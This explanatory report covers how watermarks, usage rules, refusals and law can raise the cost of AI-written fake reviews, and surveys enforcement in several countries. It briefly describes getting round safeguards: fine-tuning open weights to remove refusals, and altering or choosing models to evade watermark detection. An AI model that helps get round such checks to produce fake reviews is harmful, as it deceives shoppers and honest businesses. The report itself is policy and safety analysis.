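A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's writing so that someone with a secret key can recognise it. Watermarking would raise the cost of text for fake reviews, since marked reviews would be easy to remove.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues set out the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), and it uses the same arithmetic as output-level tone control. Before each word, the key and the preceding word select a share γ of the vocabulary, for example a quarter, as the "green" list. The program adds a bonus δ to the score of every green word and then chooses as usual. A reader notices nothing. Someone with the key counts the green tokens, G, among the text's T tokens and calculates:

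z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score measures how far the count exceeds the number expected by chance. A cutoff of z = 4 would wrongly flag about one human-written text in 30,000.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short reviews. A 33-word review, the Trustpilot average, has about 44 tokens. About 11 would be green by chance, and detection requires 23, or 52%. An 80-token review needs 45% and a 500-token article only 33%. A bonus of 2 raises the chance of a green token from 25% to 71% when many words would do equally well, so even a short review can be detected. But the bonus has no effect when only one word fits, and stock phrases about good light and fast delivery leave few choices.

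The developer of a hosted model runs the program that picks the words, so it can watermark all the output. Users of an open-weight model run that program themselves and can leave out the watermark's bonus, which the software adds and the parameters don't contain. To keep the watermark in a downloaded model, the developer has to build it into the parameters.

In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), Christ, Gunn and colleagues watermarked open models by making small secret changes to their parameters. They proved that an attacker can't remove the watermark, under certain assumptions about what the attacker knows. In tests on models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, detection fell to 50% only after an attacker's random changes to the parameters had reduced the quality of the text to 0 out of 100.

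People fine-tune open models, merge them with other models and quantise them, which means storing the parameters less precisely to save memory. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested existing watermarks against these ordinary changes in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) and found that the watermarks didn't last. A hobbyist who compresses a model to fit on a laptop could weaken the watermark without knowing it was there.

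*GaussMark* (Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin, 2025) improved on this by adding a little random noise to the model's parameters. The key-holder tests whether a text fits that noise. Generating text takes no longer, quality hardly changes, and the mark withstands moderate editing and translation into another language and back. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) trains the model to strengthen that signal while keeping text quality steady. In tests, its mark also survived paraphrasing and further fine-tuning.

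These results do more to solve the durability problem than the enforcement problem. Researchers test only the changes they think of, while a fraudster can keep altering the model until a marked review gets through. More important, a mark helps only if the fraudster uses a marked model. The developers of gpt-oss, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 have announced no mark of this kind in the weights, and copies of these models are already on computers around the world. A broker needs just one unmarked model that can write product reviews, and such a model doesn't go out of date quickly. A mark would therefore add little to the cost of fake reviews, because a broker could switch to another free model.

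A platform that removed watermarked reviews would also remove honest reviews written with AI, and would miss fraudsters who took the trouble to avoid the watermark. A durable watermark may be most useful for tracing a campaign afterward, because finding the same watermark across hundreds of accounts adds to the evidence that one supplier wrote the posts.

### Usage rules and release decisions

Some developers also restrict how their models may be used. Meta's policy for Llama 3 forbids generating fake reviews, while OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3 use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that sets no limits on what the models are used for. The difference matters little in practice, because Meta doesn't see what people generate with downloaded copies. To enforce its policy, it would have to show that a particular review came from Llama, which is very hard without a durable watermark.

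Refusals are also a weak countermeasure, because anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing. Even without fine-tuning, a request for a lamp review is unlikely to trigger a refusal.

Withholding a model can work for a while. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, its 1.5-billion-parameter language model, partly because it feared misuse. The Guardian reported at the time that a lightly altered version could produce endless positive or negative product reviews. By August two Brown University graduates had trained a copy of similar size with about $50,000 of computing, and OpenAI released the original in November. Withholding a model today would be less effective, since a university team trained SENSESHIFT, the most accurate model in the tone tests, which has 395 million parameters.

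Research on safeguards that survive tampering has concentrated on specialized knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left texts on biological threats out of a model's training data, and the model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the missing knowledge. That approach works because few ordinary tasks need such knowledge. Filtering out the ability to sound pleased with a purchase would also remove abilities that a useful writing assistant needs.

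Toolmakers have also mostly avoided legal restrictions. In December 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering any tool for generating reviews. According to the FTC, some subscribers had used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the agency cancelled the ban.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* holds a supplier liable for its customers' deception if it makes the deceptive material itself, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to deceive. Rytr met none of these conditions on the facts alleged, because its tool also had honest uses and nobody had shown that any false review was published. The agency compared blaming the toolmaker to blaming the makers of pencils and printers.

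The reasoning protects the developer of an open-weight model even more strongly, because Rytr had records of how many reviews each subscriber generated, while a developer whose users run their own copies has none. It would not protect a supplier like Reputifly, which sold the fake reviews themselves. The pencil comparison is weakened by the fact that Rytr offered a dedicated review-writing feature. A stationer who noticed a customer buying pencils by the ten thousand to forge signatures would have some reason to ask questions.

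### What the law forbids and what regulators have done with it

| Place | Law in force since | Largest penalty | Review cases by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2024 | $53,088 per violation | one order for $750,000, others pending |
| United Kingdom | April 2025 | 10% of global turnover | five open investigations, no findings |
| European Union | May 2022 | at least 4% of turnover in joint cross-border cases | national cases, such as Italy's €4 million fine on Trustpilot |
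| Singapore | 2003 fair trading law | court orders, with contempt for breach | undertakings, no fines |

The American rule bans fake reviews, payment for positive or negative reviews, undisclosed reviews by insiders, company sites presented as independent, suppression of bad reviews, and fake followers, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026). Shoppers and honest competitors can't sue under the rule, so they have to rely on state laws. Some have already filed class actions in Florida, California and Illinois.

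DLA Piper (2025) reports that by December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, against Growth Cave, which the agency accused of making false claims about earnings. On 22 December, the day it cancelled the Rytr order, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. Near Media's *5-Star Fraud*, which drew on a freedom of information request, identifies the recipients as three personal injury law firms, an accountant and six property managers. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) describes complaints that staff earned rewards for getting five-star reviews from friends and family, and says the recipients had five business days to reply.

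In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of using reviews by its own employees and vendors and of offering rewards for five-star reviews. The final order requires the company and its two principals to pay $750,000, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment*. The order also covers the company's health claims, so the payment isn't for the reviews alone.

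The pending Premium Home Service case is the clearest on review fraud. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that since 2018 the firm has taken tens of millions of dollars from well over 100,000 customers. It describes an invented electrical company with 37 reviews, at least two of which used photographs of real people, a professor and a former executive, under false names. Many supposed customers had reviewed several of the invented firms in different parts of the country at about the same time, a pattern that network software would look for. One example in the complaint dates from January 2024, before the rule took effect, so it can support the older deception claim but not a civil penalty under the rule.

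In October 2026, the FTC sued Digital Forensics Corporation, which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail. Smalley (2026), in *FTC*, reports the allegations that the company paid Uber drivers to post invented testimonials with staged photographs, and that it told unhappy customers they would get partial refunds only if they deleted their bad reviews.

If 100,000 American businesses (an invented number) bought fakes in the rule's first two years and three of them end up paying $750,000 each, the expected penalty from such cases is $22.50 per buyer. That adds about $1 to the price of each of the 22 or so reviews that survive from a package of 28, the same as the cost of the account. A funeral home wouldn't pay $750,000, so the true figure is probably lower, unless well-publicised cases lead owners to overestimate the danger.

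Britain's ban on fake reviews has been in force since April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. According to a Pinsent Masons lawyer, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) doesn't have to prove that a banned practice, such as a fake review, changed anyone's decision. The CMA sent 54 advisory letters in July 2025 and opened its first five formal cases on 27 March 2026, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*. The cases involve Feefo, the car site Autotrader, the funeral company Dignity, the delivery firm Just Eat and the food company Pasta Evangelists.

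None of them has produced a finding. Taylor Wessing (2026) expected news in September 2026, but in mid-October Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, promised an update in the coming months. Cochrane, who runs consumer protection at the CMA, reports fines of more than £11.8 million since April 2026 and seven settled cases, all about pricing. The agency can evidently collect large sums under the Act, but it hasn't yet done so in a case about reviews.

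European Union law has banned fake reviews since 28 May 2022, when amendments to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive took effect. A trader may not submit or commission false reviews, and may not state that reviews come from real buyers unless it has taken reasonable steps to check. It must also tell shoppers whether and how it checks. When national authorities examined 223 large websites before the change, they couldn't confirm that 144 of them did enough to ensure their reviews were authentic. National authorities enforce the rules, so penalties vary by country.

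The EU's AI Act requires developers, including those of open-source systems, to make generated text recognisable to machines as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. A developer can comply by releasing a system that marks its text, but this doesn't stop users from removing the mark.

Singapore relies on undertakings, or signed promises. CCCS required Lambency's owner to remove confirmed fakes within eight working days, write to the customers whose details it had used, and run a channel for reporting fakes for six months. The director also gave a personal promise, so he can't simply start again with another company. If a firm refuses, the regulator can ask a court for a declaration or an injunction, and Baker McKenzie notes that ignoring the order may be contempt. The approach is quick and gets admissions, but the firm apologizes without paying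 any money. That may be enough for a local business that depends on its reputation, but it does little to a firm that can change its name.

Courts take longer to act. News Wire's *Countdown timers and filtered reviews are now a legal risk* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a New Zealand court ordered Brand Developers, the company behind The TV Shop, to pay NZ$1,104,000, six years after some of the sales. Part of the penalty was for staff who had praised products without saying where they worked, in some cases products they had never used. A language model would have saved them a few minutes of typing per review. The company had also held back reviews of three stars or fewer unless the customer answered a follow-up email, and for a period in 2020 it published no low ratings. The judge called the conduct "deliberate and systematic".
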